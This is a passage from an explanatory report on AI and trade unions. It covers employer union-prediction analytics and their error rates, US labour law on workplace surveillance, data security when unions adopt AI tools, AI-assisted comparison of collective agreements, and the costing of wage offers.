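Suppose a company with 1,000 workers, 50 of whom are organizing, buys a tool to identify the organizers (the numbers are invented). The tool correctly flags 80 percent of the organizers, or 40 people. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950 workers, or 95 people. So only 40 of the 135 flagged workers, about 30 percent, are organizers.

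The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of workers who are organizing, c is the share of organizers the tool catches, and f is the share of other workers it wrongly flags. When p is small, the false flags come from a much larger group than the true ones and easily outnumber them. For half of the flags to be correct, this company would have to cut the false-flag rate from 10 percent to about 4. The problem is even worse at the start of a campaign, when the employer would most like to know. With only 10 organizers, the tool would produce 8 true flags and 99 false ones.

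A manager who disciplined all 135 flagged workers would mostly punish people who had nothing to do with the union, and might well give them a reason to join it. The list would still help someone investigate further, because a flagged worker is about six times as likely as the average worker to be an organizer.

The same tool is much better at comparing sites. At a second site with 1,000 workers and no organizers, it would flag about 100 people, compared with 135 at the first. Chance would typically move each total by about 10, so the gap is informative. The employer doesn't need to know which flags are correct to decide where to send a consultant, and a false alarm would waste little more than some visits.

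Those totals can also mislead. At a third site with no organizers, a bad manager might make workers so unhappy that the false-flag rate rises to 14 percent. The tool would flag 140 workers there, more than at the site with 50 organizers. An employer might not mind this mistake, since unhappy workers could organize later. Small workplaces are harder to rank. In a coffee shop with 25 workers, the tool would flag two or three if nobody were organizing and four or five if three were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That may be one reason the Whole Foods map used so much information about the surrounding area.

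Believing that they are monitored can discourage workers from organizing, even if the monitoring is inaccurate or doesn't exist. The warehouse worker in the earlier example stayed out once her risk of dismissal rose from 5 to 8 percent, even though AI tools had saved her some time. She would make the same choice if she mistakenly believed that her risk had risen that much.

### What employers spend and why they say they monitor

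In *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, Poydock, Wiggin and McNicholas (2026) estimate that US employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on lawyers and other consultants to resist unions. Secondary accounts sometimes give the $1.5 billion from the title instead. Most of the total, $1.48 billion, is law firms' revenue. The other $221 million goes to consultants who aren't lawyers, and comes from an older estimate for 2014 to 2017 that the authors adjusted for inflation and then halved.

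The estimate of the law firms' revenue starts with six large firms. It multiplies each firm's total revenue by the share of its lawyers in its labour practice, then halves the result because many of those lawyers also do other kinds of work. This leaves $282 million for the six firms combined. They had 19.1 percent of the cases at the Labor Board in 2024, and dividing $282 million by that share gives about $1.48 billion for all firms.

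The halving is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If labour work brought in only a quarter of those lawyers' revenue, total spending would be about $960 million. The law-firm figure also includes representing employers in contract negotiations and defending them against charges, and some of this work must involve unions the employers already bargain with. But the estimate leaves out employee-engagement programmes designed to detect and pre-empt organizing, so it probably misses much of the spending on surveys and risk scores.

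Public records show only a small part of what employers do to detect and resist organizing. Employers and consultants must report agreements to persuade workers about unionizing, but an exemption for "advice" covers nearly everything a consultant does without talking to workers directly. A company that sells only a risk score and never talks to workers would probably have nothing to report. Of the employers known to owe a report for 2024, 57 percent still hadn't filed three months after the deadline. In the 2025 reports, consultants disclosed $26.6 million from Amazon. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it invests more than $1 billion a year in raising pay and lowering health-care costs for its US fulfilment and transportation employees.

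Motherboard reports that a consultant charges around $2,500 a day, and HR Brew reports that some charge up to $10,000. At those prices, an employer with hundreds of sites saves a lot of money if software can identify the few that need a consultant.

Employers usually give other reasons for monitoring, such as safety, theft, customer service, staff turnover and fair measurement of performance. Many of these reasons are genuine, and the same data can serve several purposes. For example, high turnover and frequent complaints are problems for a store whether or not anyone there wants a union. Whole Foods said its map would let it address "challenges before they become problematic", and that most of its employees preferred a direct relationship with the company. In a May 2020 letter to its chief executive, published by Senator Schatz's office (2020), a group of senators objected that the company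 was interfering with workers' rights.

Matt Antonek, a consultant who has built heat maps, told HR Brew that they show whether a store is healthy, and that he tries to fix employees' biggest concerns first. Perceptyx described union prediction as "the cherry on top" for some of its clients. Workers gain if this leads to better scheduling or a less abusive manager, but the employer can reverse those changes later because it has signed no agreement. Bronfenbrenner argued in the same article that workers organize mainly to get a voice, respect and dignity, which an employer can't provide by fixing complaints. That may be true of some workers, while others may be satisfied once their complaints are fixed.

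### What US law prohibits

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organize, bargain collectively and act together over their working conditions. It protects employees even if they don't have a union, such as two warehouse workers comparing their pay or shop workers discussing schedules in a group chat. It doesn't cover supervisors, independent contractors, or farm and domestic workers. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers from interfering with, restraining or coercing employees who exercise these rights.

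The Act doesn't mention workplace surveillance, so the rules come from decades of Labor Board decisions. The Board asks whether the employer's observation was "out of the ordinary" in a way that would tend to interfere with organizing. It has ruled against employers who watched workers through binoculars, posted guards where there had been none, and photographed workers in response to union activity. A manager who happens to see workers handing out leaflets has done nothing illegal.

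Whether monitoring counts as ordinary depends on what the employer did before the campaign. A warehouse that has filmed its loading dock for three years can keep filming when workers start to organize, but it can't tell security staff to use those cameras to follow the organizers. Installing the first cameras a week after the first union leaflet carries much more legal risk. Boeing faced a Labor Board complaint in 2018 for starting to monitor union employees' hours and movements after a drive had begun, according to HR Brew. Frerick and colleagues argue that this test rewards employers for monitoring everyone early and heavily.

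The legal test is especially hard to apply to a risk score based on turnover and the distance to a union office, because such a score involves no observation of union activity. The nearest precedent may be a 1990 case about psychological tests for job applicants, in which a judge found no evidence that the tests revealed anyone's union sympathies. Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the Board, told OneZero that she knew of no ruling against merely using such tests. She thought an employer would be in more trouble if it hinted that a survey was about unions, or promised to fix complaints only if workers stayed out of a union.

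Employers can also break the law by giving the impression that they are watching, even if they aren't. A supervisor who tells an organizer "we know what you say in that group chat" could be breaking the law even if the supervisor is bluffing. Hidden monitoring doesn't create this impression while it stays hidden.

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Board's general counsel, proposed a stricter rule in memo GC 23-02. The general counsel decides which cases to bring before the Board and argues them. Abruzzo asked the Board to presume that electronic monitoring and algorithmic management are illegal when they interfere with section 7 rights. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing a legitimate business need that less intrusive means wouldn't meet. Even then, it would normally have to tell workers what technology it used, why, and what it did with the data. But a general counsel's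 memo isn't binding law, and the agency withdrew this one in February 2025, after President Trump took office, so the older test still applies.

### Where proof fails

Suppose the warehouse worker starts organizing in March and loses her job in June. The Board would apply *Wright Line*, a 1980 decision that divides the burden of proof. The general counsel, arguing her side, has to show that she took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility towards it helped motivate the dismissal. If the general counsel succeeds, the employer has to show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

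A worker who says her employer retaliated against her for organizing can easily prove that she organized, but it is harder to prove that the employer knew if it found out from software she had never heard of. No general federal law requires employers to tell employees that they are being monitored. The manager may also have seen only a flag against her name, with no explanation. Timing can be good evidence of hostility, but an employer that stores its data can weaken that evidence by waiting three months before it acts.

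Workplace tracking has made it easier for an employer to defend dismissing a union organizer. If a warehouse tracks idle time, almost every worker will exceed the limit at some point, and the company can produce an accurate record of the day the organizer did. To answer that, she needs to know how many colleagues had as much idle time and kept their jobs. If 200 others had as much and the company dismissed only four of them, that would be strong evidence that idle time wasn't the real reason for her dismissal, but the company holds all the records.

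A scheduling program that minimizes overlap between shifts, or a quota that leaves no time to talk, makes organizing harder for everyone without targeting any one worker. Workers would have to show that the software's design interfered with their rights, usually without being able to examine the software. Frerick and colleagues describe the Board's rules on algorithmic management as underdeveloped. If a risk score leads only to extra visits from managers, workers may have no dismissal to challenge.

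Most of the evidence in this section came from leaks, reporters and Labor Board cases, so workers need some luck to find out that they have a legal claim.

### Pending bills and state laws

Three federal bills would change this. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit the data employers can collect to what is strictly necessary for the job, ban its use to monitor union activity, and let workers see the data their employer holds on them. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for decisions such as dismissal, and let workers ask for a human review. The PRO Act, a much broader labour bill, would close the "advice" exemption and let workers sue employers who violate their rights. None had become law by July 2026, when Frerick and colleagues reviewed them. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to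 start again.

State laws help mainly by making monitoring visible. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of some kinds of electronic monitoring. Maine passed a stronger law in 2026. Its employers must disclose surveillance before they start using it, and workers can refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones. But the Maine law exempts safety and security cameras from the notice requirement, and none of these four laws directly addresses the use of monitoring data against organizing. (A union with a contract can negotiate its own limits, but that doesn't help workers who are still trying to form one.)

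Illinois lets workers sue employers that collect their biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, without consent. Workers can lose much of this protection if they have to consent to get the job.

California's privacy law is the only comprehensive state privacy law with any protections for workers. It limits employers to data that is reasonably necessary for purposes they have disclosed, and Frerick and colleagues argue that fighting a union can't be one of those purposes. Workers can't sue under the law to enforce that reading. But they can ask to see the data their employer has collected about them, or authorize a union to request it for them. If a few hundred workers at one company did this together, the union might learn what the employer was collecting without waiting for a leak.

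## Choosing AI tools: security, members' consent and suppliers

Organizers keep records of who supports the union, who is wavering and what each person worries about, all of which any employer would like to see. Using an AI tool on these records creates another way for them to leak. A union committee thinking of adopting a tool has to decide what task it will do, what data it will use, which servers it will run on, who may see the output, who approves the output and how to stop using the tool. Choosing the task cautiously makes the other decisions much easier.

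### The task and the data

The safest tasks use documents that the union has already published. TUC Digital Lab's *What is digital trades unionism?* describes how the TUC's technology team used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to scan six years of the team's own reports and guides and draft a blog series from them. The archive contained more than 330,000 words, or about 22 hours of reading, and probably nobody had read it all. A leak would have exposed very little, and people who had worked on the original projects could correct a bad summary.

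Legal advice is a much riskier task. TUC Digital Lab reports that Mike Clancy, leader of Prospect, a British union for engineers, scientists and other specialists, has warned that a huge rise in misleading legal advice from language models is harming employment relations. A union's own tool could make the same mistakes, and they may go unnoticed until a tribunal dismisses a member's claim.

The same task can be safe or dangerous depending on the data. If software writes the minutes of a meeting about a new website, it hardly matters who gets the recording, but an employer could learn from a strike committee's recording how long the strike fund will last. So the committee should list the documents a tool will use, and give it only what the task requires. For example, a model can sort 600 survey comments by topic without anybody's name. Removing the names may not be enough, though, since a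 comment from "the only pharmacist on nights" identifies its author.

In Britain and the EU, the law treats union membership as especially sensitive data, like health or religion. A union can process its members' data for its normal work without their consent, but it needs their consent to disclose the data outside the organization. A supplier that handles the data only on the union's instructions, under a contract, probably doesn't count as outside the organization. Using a free chatbot whose owner keeps the conversations to train new models is much harder to defend. The exemption that lets unions process data without consent also doesn't cover colleagues who have never had anything to do with the union, whom an organizing list may describe as hostile and close to a manager. The US has no general law like this, so members there depend mostly on the union's own rules.

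Members may also object to legal uses of AI. In a survey of 1,200 workers by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, according to the public radio station WLRN (2026). TUC Digital Lab describes a system that reads members' incoming emails and sorts them for advisers. A union that used such a system without telling its members would be withholding information that most workers surveyed want from their employers.

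### Whose servers

Workers sometimes keep an organizing list on an employer's account because they have that software open all day. Organizers interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) knew that management was watching for union activity on the company's Slack. AI tools create new ways to make this mistake. If a worker hosts a union call on the company's video account, an automatic note-taker may save the transcript in the company's files. The union may not find out that the company holds its records until a manager seems to know too much, or until the company dismisses the worker and shuts the account the same day, leaving the union without its only copy of the list.

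| Where the tool runs | Who can get the data | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer's account | The employer's IT staff and lawyers | A dismissed worker loses access at once |
| A worker's own free account | The supplier, or a court through the supplier or the worker | The union can't check or delete anything |
| A business account the union pays for | The supplier, within the limits of its contract, or a court | Cost, and dependence on one supplier |
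| The union's own computers, running a downloaded model | The union's administrators, or a court | Most unions lack the technical staff |

A Microsoft representative told the TUC's first AI workshop, in March 2024, that the company doesn't train its models on an organization's data when the user is logged in to a business account that the union provides. TUC Digital Lab pointed out that reps without such an account don't get this protection. This is a serious gap, because reps hear about members' problems first and most are volunteers with no union account.

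Adding Copilot to one person's Office programs cost an extra £300 a year at the time, and unions didn't qualify for the charity discount. If an hour of a staff member's time costs the union £25, the licence pays for itself if it saves them about a quarter of an hour a week. Someone who writes a lot of meeting minutes could easily save that much, but a rep who opens the program twice a month probably couldn't.

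A court can also order people to hand over their conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a steward pastes the file on a colleague's dismissal into a chatbot and asks about the weaknesses in her case. If the case goes to court, the employer's lawyers may demand that conversation. The union may not know about the conversation until the demand arrives, and by then nobody can lawfully delete it.

Even chats that a union deletes early may be preserved as evidence. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order applied until that September and exempted Enterprise customers. In February 2026 another judge in the same court ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude about his own case. US labour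 law restricts employers' questions about union activity during a lawsuit, but a union would be unwise to rely on that to protect a chat log. It is safer to keep case strategy out of chatbots unless the union's lawyer has approved the tool.

Strict security has drawbacks. One organizer in *The Future of Tech Labor* said that tools that were hard to learn shut out colleagues who weren't tech-savvy, and others found that burdensome rules made workers distrust each other. Another said that visible organizing made colleagues more comfortable supporting the union. A campaign can protect its list and strike plans without making people install a new app to read a leaflet.

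### Who may see the output

Suppose someone at a union accidentally shared a folder of staff disciplinary letters with the whole organization years ago, but nobody opened it because nobody knew it was there. The union then buys an AI assistant that answers questions from any file the user has permission to open. When a new employee asks how the union handles lateness, the answer includes a colleague's warning letter. The software worked as designed, because the employee had permission to read that letter.

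A union can cause the same problem by building its own chatbot. If the developer loads the documents through an administrator's account and the software doesn't check who is asking, every user gets answers drawn from everything the administrator could read. TUC Digital Lab recommends reviewing all permissions before starting and using models that follow them, such as Copilot for unions that already run Microsoft software. *AI on the Union Side* (Dillon, 2026), a report by the executive vice president of the Utility Workers Union of America, calls for logins on restricted documents. A committee can test for this in an afternoon by logging in as the person with the least access and asking the chatbot about salaries, disciplinary cases and the strike plan.

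### Who approves, and how to stop

All the unions at the March 2024 workshop believed that some of their staff and reps were already experimenting with AI without a policy to guide them. A ban would probably push more of this experimenting onto personal accounts. LO Sweden, a union federation, took a more practical approach with its communications team. Staff chose whether to take part, compared results at regular drop-in sessions with a research institute, and worked within firm limits, such as never using AI to depict people.

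Christina Colclough, founder of the consultancy the Why Not Lab, told a seminar that unions must establish governance, legal safeguards and clear values before they adopt any AI tools, according to EZA, a European network of workers' organizations. That order makes sense for anything involving members' data. But a union may not know what rules it needs until it has tried AI on a harmless task, such as summarizing its own published reports.

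Who sits on the approving committee affects what it will notice. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, describes a membership organization that gave the job to five people, mostly senior leaders in areas such as law, IT and data. Such a group can judge a supplier's contract well, but it leaves out the ordinary members whose data the tool will use. A union is also an employer, so if a tool will write the minutes that an administrator writes now, the union should negotiate with its own staff first, as it would expect other employers to do.

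Before signing a contract, the committee should plan how it would stop using the tool. Otherwise, the supplier may double the price at renewal, and the union may find it hard to leave because its notes exist only in the supplier's format and nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. TUC Digital Lab warned that prices could rise a lot if the AI bubble bursts. A committee can ask for a trial export, check that it opens in an ordinary spreadsheet, and get a written deadline for the supplier to delete its copy. It can also decide in advance what would end a trial, such as any leak of members' data or more than two serious mistakes in fifty sets of minutes. Open-source code also gives some protection because another developer could take it over. Poteris has released the code behind Rep Coach, the practice chatbot for reps.

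### How far unions have got

More than 40 people from British unions came to the March 2024 workshop. None of the unions thought it was ready for AI, and none had a plan or a working group. At a second workshop a year later, they placed themselves on a five-stage scale from CAST, an organization that helps non-profits with technology. At the Aware stage, a few people are looking at tools. At the Testing stage, more people experiment, but separately. At the Aligning stage, the organization brings these experiments under common rules. At the Integrating stage, it extends support to uses that have proved effective, and at the Transforming stage, it changes its services or mission.

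Most unions were at the Aware stage in 2024. A year later, most put themselves at Testing, some felt they hadn't moved, and a handful were working towards Aligning through pilot projects or guidance. These impressions come from people interested enough to attend a workshop, so British unions as a whole were probably further behind.

Participants discussed nine obstacles, most of which would apply to any new software. Unions lacked specialists who could judge a product, and staff outside technical roles knew little about AI. Unions' data was often messy or poorly secured, and they had no spare money for licences that might turn out to be worthless. Departments worked separately, no senior leader was clearly responsible for AI, and policies were missing. Some staff feared AI, while others, who used it at home, wanted to bring it in without much thought. The last obstacle, which is more specific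 to unions, is that a mistake in a union's own use of AI could discredit what it says publicly about employers' use. Most of the suggested remedies were cheap, such as unions sharing draft policies and their experience of suppliers.

Prospect's trial addressed several of these obstacles together. A working group of staff from different departments tested Copilot for a fixed period. Prospect allowed no other AI tool, so that its data would stay in its own cloud storage and suppliers couldn't train models on it. Staff used Copilot to write spreadsheet formulas and to turn recordings of meetings into minutes. They kept it out of all work with members until the union knew more. TUC Digital Lab wrote about the trial while it was still running, so the account has no results. The design is a good model for a cautious union, but even excellent results would be weak evidence about tools that advise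 members, because Prospect chose not to test any.

No later survey seems to have counted unions' own AI tools. The closest, *AI in EDU Interim survey findings on advocacy* (Albrechtsen and Jensen, 2026), covers policy and surveyed 236 representatives of education unions in 40 countries. Many of the unions monitored AI policy, but fewer helped to shape it. The barriers were similar to those in Britain and included limited resources, too little technical expertise and internal divisions.

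In Britain, 18 officers from nine education unions met monthly from September 2025 to April 2026 to work on their response to AI. According to the TUC's *Lessons from education unions building power on AI*, most unions still had no job dedicated to AI, and whoever was interested sometimes took on the work informally. Several of the nine appointed AI leads as a result of the project. The Dutch union FNV has gone further, with a programme to adopt AI across the whole organization, which TUC Digital Lab lists among its recent case studies. Unions in 2026 therefore range from the Aware stage to at least the Integrating stage, but nobody knows how many are at each.

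### Money from AI companies

In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced an AI training academy in New York, funded by $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. AFT president Randi Weingarten said that AI holds "tremendous promise but huge challenges" and that training would put teachers in charge of how schools use it. She traced the idea to a 2023 partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO. Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* lists the partnership's aims as informing workers about AI, bringing their expertise into its design, and promoting public policies on skills. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when its workers organize, and unions could use that framework directly in a campaign.

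Truthout (2026) reports several objections to the academy. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed it, wrote that if it worked for teachers, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations", which one critic took to mean that teachers were guinea pigs. Lois Weiner, an author and teacher union activist, objected that union leaders had made such decisions without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, an officer of an AFT local in California, thinks the national union has since done too much to help teachers adapt to AI and too little to organize them in their school districts.

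The AFT has about 1.8 million members, so the companies' money is roughly $13 per member. A union that size could have held a vote and paid for at least a smaller academy from its dues. But the grant hasn't stopped everyone at the AFT from working on limits to AI. Eric Rader, an AFT activist from Michigan, was a guest speaker when the nine British unions studied how to bargain over AI.

Community's programme with Google is similar on a smaller scale. Paul Thomas, a Community rep in logistics, was sceptical at first but came to see his new AI skills as "a complete game changer". Roy Rickhuss, the union's general secretary, cites an estimate that the average worker with the right skills could save a day a week. If so, an employer could offer a four-day week at full pay or get the same work from four people instead of five. Training alone doesn't settle which happens, so the union would still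 have to bargain over the saved time.

Unions disagree partly because their members do different jobs. Electricians and other building workers are getting a lot of work from the data centre boom, and their unions oppose a bill in Congress that would pause construction. Unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support the bill. The AFL-CIO, which represents unions on both sides, wants safeguards but no pause.

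### Adopting, refusing or putting members in charge

The best argument for adoption is that employers already have this software and far more staff to use it. United Nations University's *Trade Unions Must Fight AI Fire with AI Fire* makes the point in its title. Many union locals instead have grievance notes in emails, deadlines on calendars and outcomes buried in settlement documents, according to Dillon. A steward who spends less time searching can spend more time with members, and a union that has used AI should be better at questioning an employer's system. The evidence so far is mostly that staff find the tools useful for office work, which could justify buying a licence but doesn't show that AI makes a union stronger.

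People who want unions to refuse AI worry first about jobs. New technology has destroyed unions before, and Reiber and colleagues cite the International Typographical Union as an example. Paying for AI tools also sends members' dues to companies whose products may replace some of those members.

A union's choice of AI tools can also affect its credibility in bargaining. Graduate workers at the University of Chicago start contract talks in January 2027, and one of their stewards says they all agree on the right to refuse AI (King, 2026, *University of Chicago UE Members Find AI Conference Valuable*). If their union ran a chatbot for members, the university could ask why AI was good enough for the union but not for teaching. The union would have a fair answer if its own staff could also refuse to use AI. A large donation from the chatbot's maker would be harder to explain.

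Taking AI companies' money is a separate decision from using their tools. A union can pay for Copilot as it pays for its phones, without letting Microsoft use its name. In polling that the AFL-CIO cites to argue that workers trust unions on AI, unions had a net trust score of +26, and no other institution had a positive score. The federation has an interest in that result, but if it is even roughly right, an AI company benefits considerably from being publicly associated with a union.

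A third group wants members to control the tools. April Verrett, president of the Service Employees International Union, has called for "worker-led technology adoption", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*. Domestic workers already have some control over Ask Aya, an AI tool made for them. In an ordinary union, members could vote on which tasks the tool may do and which data it may use, then elect a small panel to read the supplier's contract, hear complaints and, if necessary, switch the tool off. This would answer Weiner's objection about debate, though not her objection to AI itself. It might also avoid the top-down design that Reiber and colleagues blame for the failure of UNISON's virtual branches.

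Member control would take time, and few members may want to read software contracts. Viorel Rotila, an EZA vice-president, also urges unions to build their own digital infrastructure, which would make them less dependent on suppliers. But a server run by two overworked union employees could easily be less secure than Microsoft's. Most unions would do better to rent the software and let members decide what goes into it and when to stop using it.

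## Preparing for negotiations: comparing contracts and costing offers

Many collective agreements are public, so a union risks little by giving them to an AI tool. Few bargaining committees have time to read these agreements properly, since most members also have a full-time job. If a hotel's committee wanted to compare its agreement with those of 20 similar hotels, and each took three hours to read (the numbers are invented), the reading would take 60 hours before anyone wrote a proposal.

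The bargaining committee gathers old agreements, pulls out the clauses that matter and compares them with what similar employers have signed. It asks members what they want, works out what each proposal would cost and drafts contract language. Once talks start, it tracks the offers. AI can speed up all of these tasks, but the mistakes to check for differ from one task to the next.

### From a scanned contract to a spreadsheet

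Unions and employers often change their main agreement through side letters, which are short separate agreements on one topic. For example, a 2019 letter that gave night staff an extra $1.50 an hour may exist only in a retired officer's email, where no software will find it.

Many older agreements are scans, so a program first has to turn the images into text. It then selects the passages likely to contain each clause, and a language model fills in a record of the agreement's pay rates, dates, notice periods and other terms. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, Han and Jalagam (2025), who work at the document-storage company Box, list text conversion, the choice of passages and how developers instruct the model as the three things that matter most for extracting the terms accurately.

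A good instruction is detailed. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) includes one written for commercial contracts. The model must look for 41 types of clause using only the contract's own text, include every exception and cross-reference, mark missing clauses as absent, and reread the contract before finishing. The instruction also warns about clauses that mean the opposite of what their keywords suggest, such as one that mentions a type of damages only to rule it out.

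Each of these mistakes would be easy to make with a collective agreement:

| What the documents say | What the record says | Effect on the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer "may" approve shift swaps | The employer "shall" approve shift swaps | It cites a guarantee that no other union has won |
| The parties signed in March, and the raise starts in July | The raise starts in March | It credits the other hotel with four extra months of higher pay |
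| Double time after ten hours, "except in emergencies" | Double time after ten hours | It copies a rule without noticing the loophole |
| $26 an hour, plus $1.50 at night in a side letter | $26 an hour | It thinks the other hotel's night staff earn less than they do |

A model can also mix up who owes what to whom. In an early test, *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT often named the correct parties to an obligation but swapped their roles, until the researchers explained in the prompt who owes whom in each kind of obligation.

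Models have improved since, but they still make many errors in recent tests. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared five leading general models and a small model trained on contracts, using 24 commercial agreements. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of the correct text that a model finds with the share of its returned text that is correct. For example, a model that finds 80 of 100 correct passages and also returns 20 wrong ones scores 0.80. On clauses the models had to extract as text, scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. Dispute resolution, probably the closest of these to a grievance procedure, was one of the harder ones, with scores from 0.60 to 0.79, and the small model did best on it. None of the contracts was a collective agreement, and newer models may well score higher.

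*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether six models could work out a hidden clause from the rest of the contract. Across 119 recent contracts, they picked the right clause 87 percent of the time, with 98 percent for promissory notes, which tend to follow a template, but only 76 percent for employment agreements. They were right 93.6 percent of the time when the hidden clause was the usual default, so they must have done worse on unusual ones. These results are impressive, but a tool that is supposed to report what a contract says shouldn't guess. If a page is missing from the scan, the model may fill the gap with a standard clause, when the committee is usually looking for clauses that aren't standard.

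Even a very accurate tool's output needs some checking. If the hotel committee records 20 facts from each of 20 agreements and the tool gets 95 percent of them right, 20 of the 400 entries will be wrong, and only about a third of the agreements will have no errors. Someone should check the original page for every entry that the committee plans to quote to the employer, but there is no need to recheck all 400.

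### What 30,000 Canadian agreements were worth to workers

Economists have already read collective agreements on a much larger scale. In *Do Words Matter?*, Arold, Ash and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,402 English-language agreements that Canadian unions and employers signed between 1986 and 2015, to find out whether the text around the wage tables has any economic value.

The researchers interpreted the agreements with a grammar program and a set of rules rather than a language model. The program found the subject and verb of each clause, and the rules sorted the clauses by who they were about and what they did. "Employees shall receive" gives workers a right, "the employer shall provide" puts an obligation on the firm, and "employees may request" gives workers a permission. The researchers preferred grammar because many measures of textual similarity score "workers must work from home"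 and "workers may work from home" as nearly identical.

This produced about 3.2 million clauses. Firms' obligations made up 25 percent, workers' rights 23 percent and workers' obligations 21 percent. Firms' rights made up under 1 percent, because a Canadian employer keeps the right to manage anything the agreement doesn't mention. Workers can't claim a right that isn't written down, so missing clauses matter as much to a negotiator as bad ones.

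Arold and colleagues checked in several ways whether the clauses they classed as "workers' rights" were good for workers. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compare 24,000 pairs of clauses of different types and pick the one more likely to benefit workers. It picked the workers' right 81 percent of the time. The model agreed with human labels on only 63 percent of 102 test pairs, but on 83 percent of those in which one clause was a workers' right. The researchers also matched agreements to a management survey of 125 manufacturing firms. Firms whose agreements had a larger share of workers' rights scored higher on practices such as valuing employees. The rights least like wages, such as those on discipline and recall after layoffs, predicted these practices best.

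*Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in provincial income tax to estimate what the rights are worth in wages. A tax rise makes a dollar of pay worth less to a worker but doesn't change the value of a fair disciplinary hearing, so unions would be expected to trade some pay for more rights. After tax rises, agreements did gain rights, and union members' pre-tax pay fell relative to other workers' pay. Comparing the two changes implies that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of workers' rights was worth 5.7 percent of wages in the published version and 5.4 percent in the 2024 draft. Agreements also gained rights when employers in general were hiring more, which fits the idea that workers bargain better when they could easily find another job.

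For someone who earns $28 an hour and works 2,080 hours a year, 5.7 percent is about $3,320 a year, more than a 4 percent raise would bring. But one standard deviation is a large difference, roughly that between the median agreement and one ahead of 84 percent of agreements, if they follow a bell curve. The figure also assumes that tax changes affect agreements only in the way the theory describes, and a committee can't use it to work out what its own seniority clause is worth.

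The method also has limits that matter more in bargaining than in economics. The researchers left out wage schedules and appendices, which a committee badly needs. Their rules also depend on phrasing. "Employees shall be paid double time" counts as a workers' right, while "the employer shall pay double time" counts as the firm's obligation, though the money is the same. These differences may largely average out across 30,000 agreements, but a committee that counted "rights" in 20 agreements could easily rank one highest just because it used more passive verbs.

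### Comparing employers and asking members

Some unions are building tools for these comparisons. The Utility Workers Union of America has started to add AI to its national contract database. Dillon writes that local unions will be able to search it by concept, such as "contracting out" or "just cause" (the usual standard for discipline), and get excerpts that cite the contract and article. The earlier search, by file name, helped only people who already knew which contract they wanted. The union also plans to let locals compare wage structures, severance formulas and newer language on matters such as remote work. A database like this would help a local whose experienced negotiator has just retired, but the union has published no figures on the database's accuracy.

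A team of four students built a similar tool for UNITE HERE, which represents over 300,000 hospitality and service workers in North America. According to Harvey Mudd College's *RAG-powered Union Contract Explorer* (2026), the tool uses retrieval to find and compare contracts, cites its sources, and runs on a local model so that negotiators' questions stay private. An employer would learn a lot from seeing a week of searches about severance pay. For international comparisons, WageIndicator's *Identifying Collective Bargaining Practices on AI in the European services sectors* describes a database of more than 3,000 agreements from 75 countries, whose clauses staff have labelled and coded.

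Other tools compare the employer's offer with the union's own model agreement. TUC Digital Lab mentions a "contract bot" that does this for reps, but doesn't name the union or give results. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains how such a tool can split the model agreement into key ideas, ask a language model whether the other document contains each one, and then look for the passage that supports the answer. Suppose the model agreement requires 14 days' notice of a shift change and the employer offers "reasonable notice". A crude tool would report that the offer covers notice, but a rep who reads the two passages side by side will see that the employer's version doesn't specify a number of days.

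Choosing which employers to compare also takes judgement. In the Canadian agreements, a contract covering 100 times as many workers had about 80 percent more clauses on average, so a 60-room hotel's contract will look much weaker than a casino resort's on almost any checklist. The employer will pick its own comparisons, probably in towns with lower rents, so the committee should be ready to explain why its list is fairer.

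Members may not care about the largest gap in the contract comparison. AI can sort their survey comments quickly, but it can't supply the views of people who didn't reply. Suppose a workplace has 300 day workers and 100 night workers, and scheduling is the top priority for 60 of the 150 day workers who answer and eight of the ten night workers who do. That is 42.5 percent of respondents. Weighting the two shifts by their true size raises the figure to 50 percent, but this relies heavily on ten people, and it would be better to talk to the night shift. The survey should also make members choose between demands, because nearly everyone wants higher pay and better schedules, and the committee needs to know which they would give up.

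### Costing an offer

Suppose the employer offers either a 4 percent raise, or a 3 percent raise plus a one-time payment of $1,500. A full-time worker on $28 an hour earns $58,240 for 2,080 hours. With no later raises in a three-year agreement, the offers compare like this:

| Gain for the worker | 4% raise | 3% raise plus $1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year | $2,330 | $3,247 |
| Three years | $6,989 | $6,742 |
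| Hourly rate at the end | $29.12 | $28.84 |

The second offer pays $917 more in the first year but $247 less over three years. The first offer's extra percentage point is worth $582 a year, so it makes up for the $1,500 in a little over two and a half years. After that, the worker with the lower rate still earns $582 less each year, and the next negotiation starts from $28.84 an hour.

A committee that looked only at the $28 worker would miss that different members do better under different offers. Over three years, full-time workers who earn less than about $24 an hour do better with the one-time payment. A worker earning $20 an hour gains $252 from it, while one earning $40 loses $996. A half-time worker earning $28 gains $626 if part-timers get the full $1,500, which the employer's offer may not yet specify. Anyone who expects to leave within two years also has reason to prefer the one-time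 payment, and someone paying 20 percent interest on a credit card might too.

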